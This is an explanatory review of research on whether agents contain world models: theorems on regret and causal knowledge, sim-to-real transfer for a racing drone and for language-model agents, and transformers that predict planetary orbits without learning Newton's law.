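Unlike manipulability, the reachability condition doesn't require the agent to control anything. If a light changes colour at random, every colour is reachable no matter what the agent does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) observes that the goals in the original proof don't require an agent to move intelligently, only to know which of two events is more likely when it moves at random.

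The agent manipulates the environment through its actions, and the transition probabilities specify what happens when it chooses an action in a given state. The agent sees the whole state, so no hidden variable can influence both its choice and the result. Its choice is therefore an intervention, and the model describes the effects. If pressing a button has no effect on a light, an accurate model gives the same probabilities for the light whether or not the agent presses the button. Because every state is reachable, the agent can eventually test every action in every state as often as it likes.

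The model covers only interventions the agent itself can make. To plan treatments, a doctor needs to know how each one changes the combination of disease and fever, but not which of the two causes the other. The direction of causation matters if someone else starts removing the patients' fevers, because that changes the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one.

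An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. If one grip succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, a robot only has to know which is better, and it would make the same choice if the rates were 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that the decisions of such an agent, even a perfect one, don't narrow down the possible values of any individual transition probability.

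The model can also omit rare events. For a transition that occurs once in a thousand attempts, the error bound for a perfect agent with goals of 1,001 steps is 0.0014, which is larger than the transition's probability of 0.001. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem without knowing that a rare accident is possible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its model. But the average error of the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that satisfy its conditions. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for an agent to have learned an accurate model, at least in small environments.

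The 2026 extension covers agents that sometimes choose their actions at random. The estimates are less accurate for these agents, because an agent can mix two actions instead of learning exactly which is better. The extension also applies the theorem to environments that the agent only partly sees, but the result depends on how researchers define the goals. If every state looks the same to the agent and the rest of the original framework is unchanged, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it.

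### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that agents with such low regret exist. As in the fever example, the training data may not determine which causal model is right. Richens and Everitt therefore suggest using known limits on causal discovery to prove limits on transfer. Richens and colleagues add that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent will have to keep learning while it acts.

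The theorems also don't show that an agent contains an explicit model or uses one to plan. A table that listed the best decision for every value of q would satisfy Richens and Everitt's conditions. No single entry would contain the disease rate of 80%, but an observer could calculate it from the value of q at which the decision changes from "prescribe" to "don't prescribe", 0.375. In this sense, the model is information that an observer can extract from the agent's behaviour. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network represents this information in a form it can use for other tasks.

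The causal theorem is not trivial, because the agent only reports decisions, and these determine relations between variables that the agent may never have observed. One could still object that the theorem assumes most of what it proves, since an agent that responds correctly to every described intervention plainly knows a lot about interventions. Richens and colleagues partly concede this, writing that assuming low regret under interventions amounts to assuming a causal model from the start. They also warn that using such behaviour as evidence for a model inside a network risks circular reasoning.

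The goal theorem is less open to this objection, because it assumes the agent succeeds at tasks in an unchanged environment. Its proof needs only a small set of goals, so an agent that is good at those has, at least in principle, enough information in its policy to reach any other goal in that environment. An agent with a narrower task may need to know much less. For example, a doctor in one hospital where the rate of disease never falls below 60% can make the best decision by always prescribing, without knowing the exact rate or what causes the disease.

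## A racing drone and language-model agents trained in simulation

Richens and colleagues proved what an agent must know to cope with new conditions, but they didn't show how to train one. Practice in the real world is slow and mistakes can break a robot, so engineers often train agents in a simulator. The simulator only approximates the real world, and the resulting loss of performance when the agent acts there is called the sim-to-real gap. Engineers can reduce the gap by measuring and correcting the simulator's errors, or by varying the simulator during training until the agent can cope with a range of possible worlds.

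### Correcting the simulator with real flights

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues took the first approach with Swift, an autonomous drone that raced against three human champions (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport (University of Zurich, *Drone race*). Each lap was 75 metres long and passed through seven gates, and the first drone to complete three laps won. At this level, drones fly faster than 100 km/h, which makes aerodynamic forces hard to model and blurs the camera images, so a drone easily loses track of its position.

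Swift's perception system estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation from a camera, a motion sensor and the gates it recognises. A small neural network, the control policy, turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. The policy learned in a simulator by reinforcement learning, trying out commands and adjusting itself to earn more reward. It earned reward for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in view and flying smoothly, and lost reward for crashing. A hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for 100 million steps in total, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

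This first policy then flew the real track three times, for about 50 seconds altogether. It steered by exact positions from a motion-capture system, while the drone also recorded estimates from its onboard sensors. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the two to measure the perception errors, and compared real with simulated accelerations to measure the errors in the simulator's physics. The perception errors looked random, so they fitted a statistical model that could generate new errors of the same kind. The physics errors were largely the same each time, so for any state of the drone, the corrected simulator added the average error from the five most similar recorded moments. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in this simulator before it raced.

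The method used more than fifty seconds of real data. Kaufmann and colleagues had already fitted the simulator's aerodynamic forces to flights on the same track, and its motor and battery models to logs from the drone. Even before the correction, the simulator predicted the commands to each motor with an error below 1%, so the correction only had to fix the remaining errors in a very good simulator.

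The method also assumes that the retrained policy flies roughly where the first one did, because the recorded errors are a poor guide to other states. To check this, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the errors again with the retrained policy and used them to train a third. In simulation, the second and third policies' lap times differed by only 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds between Swift and the human pilots, so one round of correction was enough on this track.

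| Opponent | Title | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races. If two pilots were evenly matched, a given one of them would win at least 15 about one time in five, so the wins alone don't establish that Swift was better. The times are stronger evidence, since Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's. Swift also had some advantages unrelated to learning. It reacted to its sensors within 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But the human pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second.

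### What happened without the corrections, and what defeated Swift

Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift's policy in simulation with three methods that lacked its corrections. One was a policy trained with ideal physics and perfect perception, another was trained with randomly varied physics and observations, and the third followed a precomputed fastest path. All three completed the track under ideal conditions. When either the physics or the perception became realistic, none of the three finished a lap, while Swift's policy finished with slightly slower times. Giving the other methods the same model of perception errors helped all three, but only Swift's policy completed the track reliably.

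This comparison favours Swift, because the test simulated perception errors with the same model used in Swift's training. It shows that small errors are enough to make a fast drone crash, but only the races could show that the model of those errors was right. The randomised policy's failure is weak evidence against randomisation in general, since the result depends on what the designer varies and by how much.

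In the real races, Swift lost four times by colliding with its opponent, four times by hitting a gate and twice by being slower. It had no information about the other drone and flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind. The human pilots could slow down when they had a safe lead.

The humans also coped better with changed conditions. After a crash at full speed, they could keep flying if the drone still worked, whereas Swift had never been trained to recover from a crash. Swift's perception also relied on the track looking as it had in training. The Japanese research agency NEDO gives the example of a room that is too brightly lit. Brighter lights don't change the physics of flight, so Swift's corrections to it would still have been right, but the gate detector's training images did not cover such lighting. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training the detector and the model of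 perception errors under more varied conditions, which would add some randomisation to a method based on correction.

### Randomising the simulator

The second approach, domain randomisation, changes the simulator at the start of each training episode. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, describe how OpenAI used it in 2018 to train a robot hand to handle objects. The hand's policy trained entirely in simulation, with random values for friction, joint damping and the object's appearance. It then controlled the real hand without further training. Engineers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that the random variations are likely to include real-world conditions.

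A single policy has to work in all these worlds, although the best action may differ between them. Suppose a robot has to push a box across a floor that is either rough or slippery, and the two floors look the same. A hard push works only on the rough floor, and a gentle one only on the slippery floor. If the robot has no memory, its chance of pushing hard is the same every time. Whatever that chance is, on one of the floors at least half its pushes will fail on average. A robot with memory can push hard once and switch to gentle pushes if that fails, so at most one push fails.

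The robot needs both memory and training on varied floors. If it has trained only on rough floors, memory doesn't help, because it has had no reason to learn to switch. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives a similar result from control theory. For some collections of physical systems, no fixed linear rule that reacts only to the present state can keep every system stable, but a rule that also uses some of the past can stabilise them all.

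Swift's control network stores only its last command, though the perception system tracks the drift in its position estimates. The network needs no more memory because it only has to work in one environment, and Kaufmann and colleagues measured the simulator's errors for that environment in advance. A policy trained by randomisation has to do part of that measuring while it acts.

### A bound on the gap between simulation and reality

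Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of M worlds with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities, and assume that the real world is one of them. Training is supposed to find the policy with the highest average payoff over all M worlds. The gap is the payoff of the best policy for the real world minus the payoff of this policy, over H steps worth at most 1 each. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, if it chooses its actions well. Up to a constant factor, the gap is then at most

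D √( M³ H log(MH) )

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the gap grows only with the square root of H. If a task lasts 100 times as long, the gap is about 10 times as large, so the gap per step falls to about a tenth. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the agent can quickly find out which world it is in, and the gap grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H.

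The square root comes from worlds that are hard to tell apart. Suppose one push works slightly more often than the other. If the difference is 10 percentage points, the robot needs roughly 100 pushes to find out which is better, with about 10 extra failures along the way. If the difference is 0.1 points, it won't find out in 10,000 pushes, but always choosing the worse one causes only 10 extra failures. The worst case is in between, at a difference of 1 point, where the robot needs about all 10,000 pushes to find out and can have around 100 extra failures, the square root of 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid a loss of this order in every set of worlds.

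The proof requires no knowledge of what the trained policy does. Suppose a simple policy that first tests the world and then acts accordingly loses at most 5 in each of ten worlds, one of which is the real one. The policy with the lowest average loss must then average at most 5, so its ten losses add up to at most 50. Since none of them is negative, its loss in the real world is also at most 50. Ben-David's guarantee for reweighted inputs uses similar reasoning, with inputs in place of worlds.

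The same step shows why the range of randomisation matters. Friction can take infinitely many values, so the simulator will never draw exactly the right one. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the policy earns similar payoffs in worlds close to the real one, and they divide the bound by the probability of drawing such a world. Suppose a value counts as close if it falls in an interval around the true value that covers a fifth of the parameter's range. The probability is 20% for one parameter but about one in ten million for ten independent parameters, which makes the bound useless. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) makes this objection and concludes that the designer needs strong prior knowledge to choose the distribution. It recommends training for the worst world in the set instead of the average one.

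Randomisation has worked on real robots with many parameters, so the bound is probably far too pessimistic for them. But the requirement that the agent can always return to earlier states matters in practice. Chen and colleagues prove that without it the gap can grow in proportion to H. A robot hand that drops an object can start again if somebody picks it up, but a racing drone that misjudges the air at the first gate may have no second attempt, so there is good reason to measure the errors before the race.

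Correction and randomisation therefore rely on different things staying the same. Correction works only if the simulator's error is small, engineers can measure it against something more accurate, and it stays the same when the policy is used. Randomisation doesn't require anyone to know the real parameters, but they must lie within the simulated range, and the policy must infer enough about them from its recent experience before a mistake does too much damage.

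### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions the model writes and returns the results as text. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning in purpose-built software environments, such as a mock online shop. In use, an agent will have to handle other websites, tools and tasks, so the question is again how much of the training carries over.

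Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two versions of the language model Qwen2.5 in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. Success rates rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the training environment, but by only about 3.4 points on average in the other four. The table gives the results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter version. The last column gives averages for each test environment.

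| Environment | Task | Gain after training in it | Average gain after training in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Moving around a grid world | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| TextCraft | Crafting items as in Minecraft | 47.3 | 4.2 |
| WebShop | Finding a product in an online shop | 57.9 | 3.9 |
| SearchQA | Answering questions with a search engine | 14.9 | −0.1 |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in several rooms | 65.4 | −1.4 |

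Harder tasks in a familiar environment were much less of an obstacle. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised this model's success on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The largest gain between environments came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop, where success rose from 28.6% to 47.1%. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, which works in both a shop and a search engine.

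Xi and colleagues attribute the poor results in ALFWorld and SearchQA to strict rules about valid actions and uninformative feedback. In ALFWorld, every invalid action produces the same message, that nothing happens, so the agent can't tell what it did wrong. This can be only part of the explanation, because agents trained in other environments improved in TextCraft, which is equally strict and also rewards only complete success.

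Training in one environment could also reduce success in another. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's success rate in WebShop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and WebShop does not, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent had come to depend on the list. But the smaller model's success rate in WebShop rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training, so the missing list does not always have this effect.

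*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that training in one environment lowered success in others more often than it raised it. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. In one series, the model first learned from recorded episodes in three of these and then trained by reinforcement learning in one. Its success in the other environments fell in all twelve comparisons. The two studies differ in models, environments and preparation, so it isn't surprising that one found a small average gain and the other a loss. Both trained small models from 2024, and larger ones may transfer better.

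Similarity between environments was a poor predictor of transfer. SciWorld's tasks resemble ALFWorld's, but training in ALFWorld lowered agents' success rate in SciWorld from 18% to 10%, while training in Sokoban lowered it only to 13%. Liu and colleagues noticed that the training environments that least reduced success elsewhere gave the agent more text to read and needed longer plans. With only four environments, this could easily be a coincidence, so they tested the effect of more text directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw. For example, a household task might mention a monitor showing a shopping page. The goals, rewards and effects of actions stayed the same.

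After ordinary training in WebShop, average success in the other three environments fell from 18.0% to 13.3%. When distracting details were added during training, it fell only to 17.7%, so they prevented most of the loss but did not improve the agent's performance. Adding these details randomises only what the agent sees. The agent might therefore learn to ignore irrelevant text, but it can't learn how a new environment responds. Liu and colleagues also report that letting the model reason in writing before it acts helped to preserve its performance in other environments.

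### Which changes hurt agents most

Environments such as BabyAI and WebShop differ in so many ways that a drop in success has many possible causes. A better test changes only one thing. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) changes the names of the actions, and a program translates the new names into the old ones for the original environment. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error message. Goals, rewards and the effects of actions stay the same, so an agent that fails must have relied on the names.

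Language-model agents often rely on superficial details of their tools and instructions. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) cites studies in which renaming tools, rephrasing requests or adding similar tools lowered accuracy, and in which the order of equivalent tools affected which one the agent chose. The paper proposes pairing each training interface with a copy in which only the descriptions and required inputs identify the right tool. Agents trained this way did better with unfamiliar interfaces than agents that had only practised with several interfaces.

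*AgentRobustBench* (2026) compares different kinds of change and explicitly treats them as a sim-to-real problem. Across 21 models, changes to what the agent observes did little harm. Changes to the tool information that matters for the reward, and to what happens after an action, such as errors while a tool is running, remained difficult, and larger models did not consistently do better. The paper also applies domain randomisation, training a 3-billion-parameter model with altered tools and requests. This closed about 27% of the gap caused by errors after actions, although training had included no such errors. The paper attributes this to the agent having learned to keep trying, which helps with both kinds of change.

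An agent that tries again after an error uses its recent experience, much as the robot does after a failed push. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning that trains this ability more directly by teaching an agent how to explore and adapt. Agents with ordinary training on four kinds of ALFWorld task were tested on two other kinds, and succeeded on 58.1% of one and 36.0% of the other. The new method improved these results by 23% and about 14%.

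### Simulated customers and real ones

Many agents deal with people, and developers often use a second language model to play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well this works on 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases when people played the customer, but it did better with most general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of cases.

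The simulated customers were too helpful. They volunteered order numbers and other details that people left out until asked, and they rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. An agent trained with such customers would get little practice in asking for missing information. The study didn't measure that effect because it didn't involve training the agent. The people were also playing roles, so real customers might differ even more from the simulated ones.

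Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct one of the models by using their findings to write it a more realistic description of a customer, which they tested on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but the average difference between simulated and real success rates, with tasks grouped by difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues could measure each of Swift's errors separately and subtract it, but a customer's politeness, patience and knowledge affect one another, so making one of them more realistic can make the whole conversation less realistic.

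The automatic reward in these tasks has a similar problem, because it checks only whether the database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The customers may be wrong in some of these cases, because they can't see the database. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the reward does not distinguish a botched task from a correct refusal of a request that company rules forbid. An agent trained on this reward could get better at the benchmark without becoming more useful to customers.

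### Physics, meaning and consequences

For Swift, the simulation had to match reality in the acceleration that follows a given command in a given state and in the error of a given position estimate. The track, the drone and the air were the same in the flights used to measure these quantities as in the races. Kaufmann and colleagues did not try to transfer the policy to another track, and their corrections depend on the track, the drone and its sensors.

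Language-model agents have to transfer more than the drone does, between environments that have less in common. Opening a fridge in ALFWorld and filtering products in WebShop share no mechanism that an engineer could measure in one and correct in the other. The two environments can share the meanings of words, so that an unfamiliar tool does what its description would lead a reader to expect. They can also share general facts about consequences, such as that a more specific search returns fewer irrelevant results, or that a failed action usually fails again if repeated unchanged. The renaming tests, which vary the words but keep the consequences fixed, show that agents often learn particular names instead of meanings.

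There is some evidence that knowledge of consequences transfers. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained a small model to act in ALFWorld and to predict what its actions would do. The model's success rate in WebShop was 10.8%, compared with 5.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate test within the training environments, most of the benefit disappeared when the predicted consequences were wrong, so extra practice alone does not explain the benefit. But the model still failed in WebShop about nine times out of ten, so it had not learned the task. The theorem about causal models gives a reason to expect this, since knowing the consequences of actions in one environment does not determine them in another.

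*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a model that simulates the environment instead of acting in it. Reinforcement learning on predicting a computer terminal's responses to commands raised the model's score on that task from 32.8 to 47.0. It also raised scores by 5 to 12 points on software engineering, web search and calls to other tools, which were not part of this stage of training. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. However, the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn anything new about environments. The training may mostly have taught the model to use what it had already learned from text about terminals, websites and programs. In that case, the transfer depends on how well that text describes the environments the model has to simulate.

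## Models that predict planetary orbits without learning gravitation

A model can predict an environment accurately without learning the law that governs it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. If it had, the law should have helped it with new tasks.

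The training data described 10 million systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The model received the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun) and was rounded into one of 7,000 bins. The model had 109 million parameters, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new systems. Their squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planet had not moved.

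### The inductive-bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner needs such a tendency to do better than guessing. Vafa and colleagues reason that a model that has learned a law should easily learn other functions of the quantities in that law.

The same paper illustrates the probe with a simpler case, in which a piece starts on the first of five squares in a row and a model reads its moves. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end on the second square. A researcher gives each square a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the model on a few sequences, each paired with the label of its final square. If the model keeps track of the piece's square, it will give both sequences the same label, but it may not if it relies on something else, such as the last move.

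The researcher repeats this with 100 random labellings, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. One score measures how often sequences that end on the same square get the same label, and another measures how often sequences that end on different squares get different labels. A perfect model scores 1 on both and an uninformative one scores 0. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although it always predicted legal next moves.

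For planets, the physical state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) takes the place of the squares. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples, using a different random linear function of the state to generate the outputs in each dataset. They trained a copy of the model on each dataset and had every copy predict outputs for the same new orbits. Two points in nearly the same state have nearly the same value under any such function, so each copy should predict similar values for both. For comparison, an "oracle" learned the same functions from the true state.

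Unlike the oracle, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. This suggests that it did not use the Newtonian state to generalize from examples, at least not in a form it could easily reuse.

A model can do poorly on the probe and still transfer some of what it learned. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the moves of the board game Othello, then trained it to identify which player had more pieces. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without the earlier training. Yet the earlier training had left one of its probe scores almost unchanged and lowered the other from 0.84 to 0.62. Other models trained on Othello often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still got the legal moves right. Partial information about the state can evidently be enough for some new tasks.

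### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also tested the force law directly. The force between a star of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. They gave the model the correct force, as an arrow with a length and a direction, at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and trained it to predict the rest. The predictions were poor. A simple method that knew the true state and used the two most similar labelled points did well, so the examples contained enough information.

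In a larger test, the model learned to predict only the strength of the force in 10,000 two-body systems. The training data included two labelled points from each test system. Because the masses in a system never change, these points determine everything about the force except how it depends on distance. Vafa and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the model's predictions.

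| Sample | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas leave out distance, and none contains both masses. The same search found Newton's law all five times when run on the oracle's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But the five samples are random selections from one model's predictions, and it seems more likely that these predictions follow no short formula, so the search returns a different poor fit each time. Either way, the model had not learned to apply Newton's law, and the table is only weak evidence that it had learned five other laws.

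### The scope of Kepler's third law

Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits in the early 17th century, decades before Newton explained them. He found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Under his third law, the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to orbit once) is proportional to the cube of half the longest diameter of its orbit.

Newton's law explains this rule and its limits. On a circular orbit of radius a, a planet accelerates towards its star at a rate of 4π²a/T². The gravity of a star of mass M produces an acceleration of GM/a². Setting the two equal gives

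T² = 4π²a³ / (GM)

The same formula holds for elliptical orbits if the planet is much lighter than the star. With T in years, a in AU and M in solar masses, it becomes T² = a³/M.

| Mass of the star | T²/a³ | Period at 1 AU | Period at 4 AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 1 (the Sun) | 1 | 1 year | 8 years |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 years | 4 years |

An astronomer who studied only the Sun's planets would find that T²/a³ equals 1 for all of them in every century. The relation is therefore stationary and invariant across planets. It is also manipulable, since moving a planet to a wider orbit would lengthen its year as the rule predicts. But if she used the same constant for planets orbiting a star four times as heavy as the Sun, she would predict periods twice as long as the true ones. A stable regularity can fail outside the range where it was observed because it may depend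 on something that never varied within that range, in this case the mass of the star.

Part of Kepler's law does transfer. The period still grows with the size of the orbit in the same way, and only the constant changes. If the astronomer observes one planet of the heavier star, at 1 AU with a period of half a year, she can set the constant to 0.25 and correctly predict a period of four years for a planet at 4 AU. She doesn't need to know why the constant changed. If she knows from Newton's law that the constant depends on the star's mass, she can also calculate it from an independent estimate of that mass before observing any planet.

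Newton's law also covers systems that Kepler's rules don't fit, whatever constant is used. A planet that moves between two stars of similar mass generally does not follow an ellipse, but Newton's law still gives the force on it at every point. Liu points out in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026) that Newtonian mechanics also has limits. Its formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², gives a value that is less than 1% too low at a tenth of the speed of light but more than 60% too low at 87% of it. In Woodward's terms, Newton's law is invariant over a wider range of changes than Kepler's rules, but not over all changes.

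### Whether the data and the test could reveal the law

The transformer's training data didn't favor Newton's law over Kepler's laws, because both predict the same positions for every training sequence. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each orbit from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a fixed ellipse at any time. The mass of the star varied, so a single constant for all systems would have failed, but the model could estimate each system's constant from the earlier positions in the sequence. A preference for simple rules wouldn't have done much to favor Newton's law either, because an ellipse is also simple.

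The data also contained very little information about the planets' masses. Heavy and light planets at the same distance accelerate equally, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including labelled points from each test system. They also trained a model on systems of two bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both reveals the masses. This model did no better on the probe, and the formula recovered from its force predictions was m₁/e^r.

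The training data explain why the transformer could predict orbits without Newton's law, but they don't fully explain its failure. A model that had learned Kepler's ellipses well should encode the planet's distance from the star. Given two labelled forces from the same system, it should be able to learn how force depends on that distance.

Another objection is that a model may know a law without applying it in the test. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of 450 points. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. These models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Their failure shows that they didn't recognise where the law applied, which is a different problem from not having learned it. Both problems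 matter for transfer, because a model can't use a law in a new task if it doesn't recognise that the law applies.

### Smoothness, stability and locality in time

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released and traces much of its failure to the way it received its data. Each of the 7,000 coordinate bins starts training as an unrelated symbol, so the model has to use the data to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The model learned this ordering only roughly. The best linear prediction from its internal representations explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and the points of a circular orbit formed four blurred clusters. A model without accurate positions cannot calculate distances, which it needs to calculate forces.

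A larger model did not solve this problem. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that giving each symbol more than about eight internal dimensions helped little. With 7,000 bins, 768 dimensions were no better than 32 and possibly worse. More data helped, but doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins helped most, but it made the predictions coarser.

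Liu and colleagues instead gave a new model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which built in smoothness by making nearby positions similar from the start. But when the model used its own predictions as inputs, small errors accumulated, and its predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the model to correct such errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the best models with bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

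It still represented ellipses better than forces, until Liu and colleagues limited how far back it could look. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's last two positions are nearly enough to calculate the next one over a short interval Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

For example, let GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, and suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04 to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the planet's true position to three decimal places. A model that is given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to many points, which favors calculating the force instead.

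| Number of past positions | Force explained by a linear reading | Shape of the ellipse explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The model with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would favour the Keplerian model. The Newtonian model appeared only because the researchers built in the assumption of locality in time, which made predictions slightly less accurate.

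Liu and colleagues suggest that learning the mechanism is necessary for reliable predictions in radically new situations, but they did not test this. GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, was 1 in all their data, so the model could learn the force as a function of position without learning that it depends on the star's mass. If the mass varied, the model would need at least three precise positions to infer it, because two give the planet's velocity but not how gravity is changing that velocity. In the weekly sequences of Vafa and colleagues, the Sun's gravity moves a planet at 1 AU about 0.015 AU away from a straight line at each step, roughly the width of one bin. At 10 AU the effect is a hundred times smaller. A model with such data needs a long history to estimate the star's mass, so it would be wrong to assume that a short memory is enough.

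The two studies also use different tests. Liu and colleagues read the force from the network's internal activity, while Vafa and colleagues measured how well a model learned new tasks. Researchers may be able to read a quantity from a model's activity even if the model can't reuse it. As another remedy, Liu proposes training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems whose paths can't be predicted by continuing an ellipse. This would remove the ambiguity from the data instead of relying on the designer to choose the right restriction.

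### Physical laws in video models

Developers also hope that models trained to generate video will learn physics from the videos. An early systematic test, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), found good results within the training range but very poor ones outside it. The models trained on up to 3 million simulated videos of balls that rolled, collided or fell, and then continued new videos from the first three frames. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest model in the main comparison had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the 0.010 error that comes from measuring velocity in a perfect video. For sizes and speeds outside the range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it.

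New combinations of familiar objects were easier. In another simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, giving 70 possible combinations. When Kang and colleagues trained a model on six combinations, human judges found 67% of its videos of new combinations physically implausible. The share fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. But the model trained on six combinations seemed to have enough data for those six, since only 3% of its videos of them were implausible.

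Outside the training range, the models seemed to imitate the most similar training video. One model was trained only on fast balls, some moving right and some moving left. When it continued a video of a slow ball moving right, the ball sometimes reversed direction. Another was trained only on red balls and blue squares, and when given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square. A rolling ball kept its speed in every training video, and that rule would have transferred perfectly, but the models instead learned which speeds and shapes were common.

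Newer models can learn more than this. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six large pretrained video models to 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, training them only to reproduce the videos. Before this training, none of the models could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, all six showed the lamp swinging most strongly when the ceiling shook at the lamp's natural frequency, and five kept the lamp on the correct arc.

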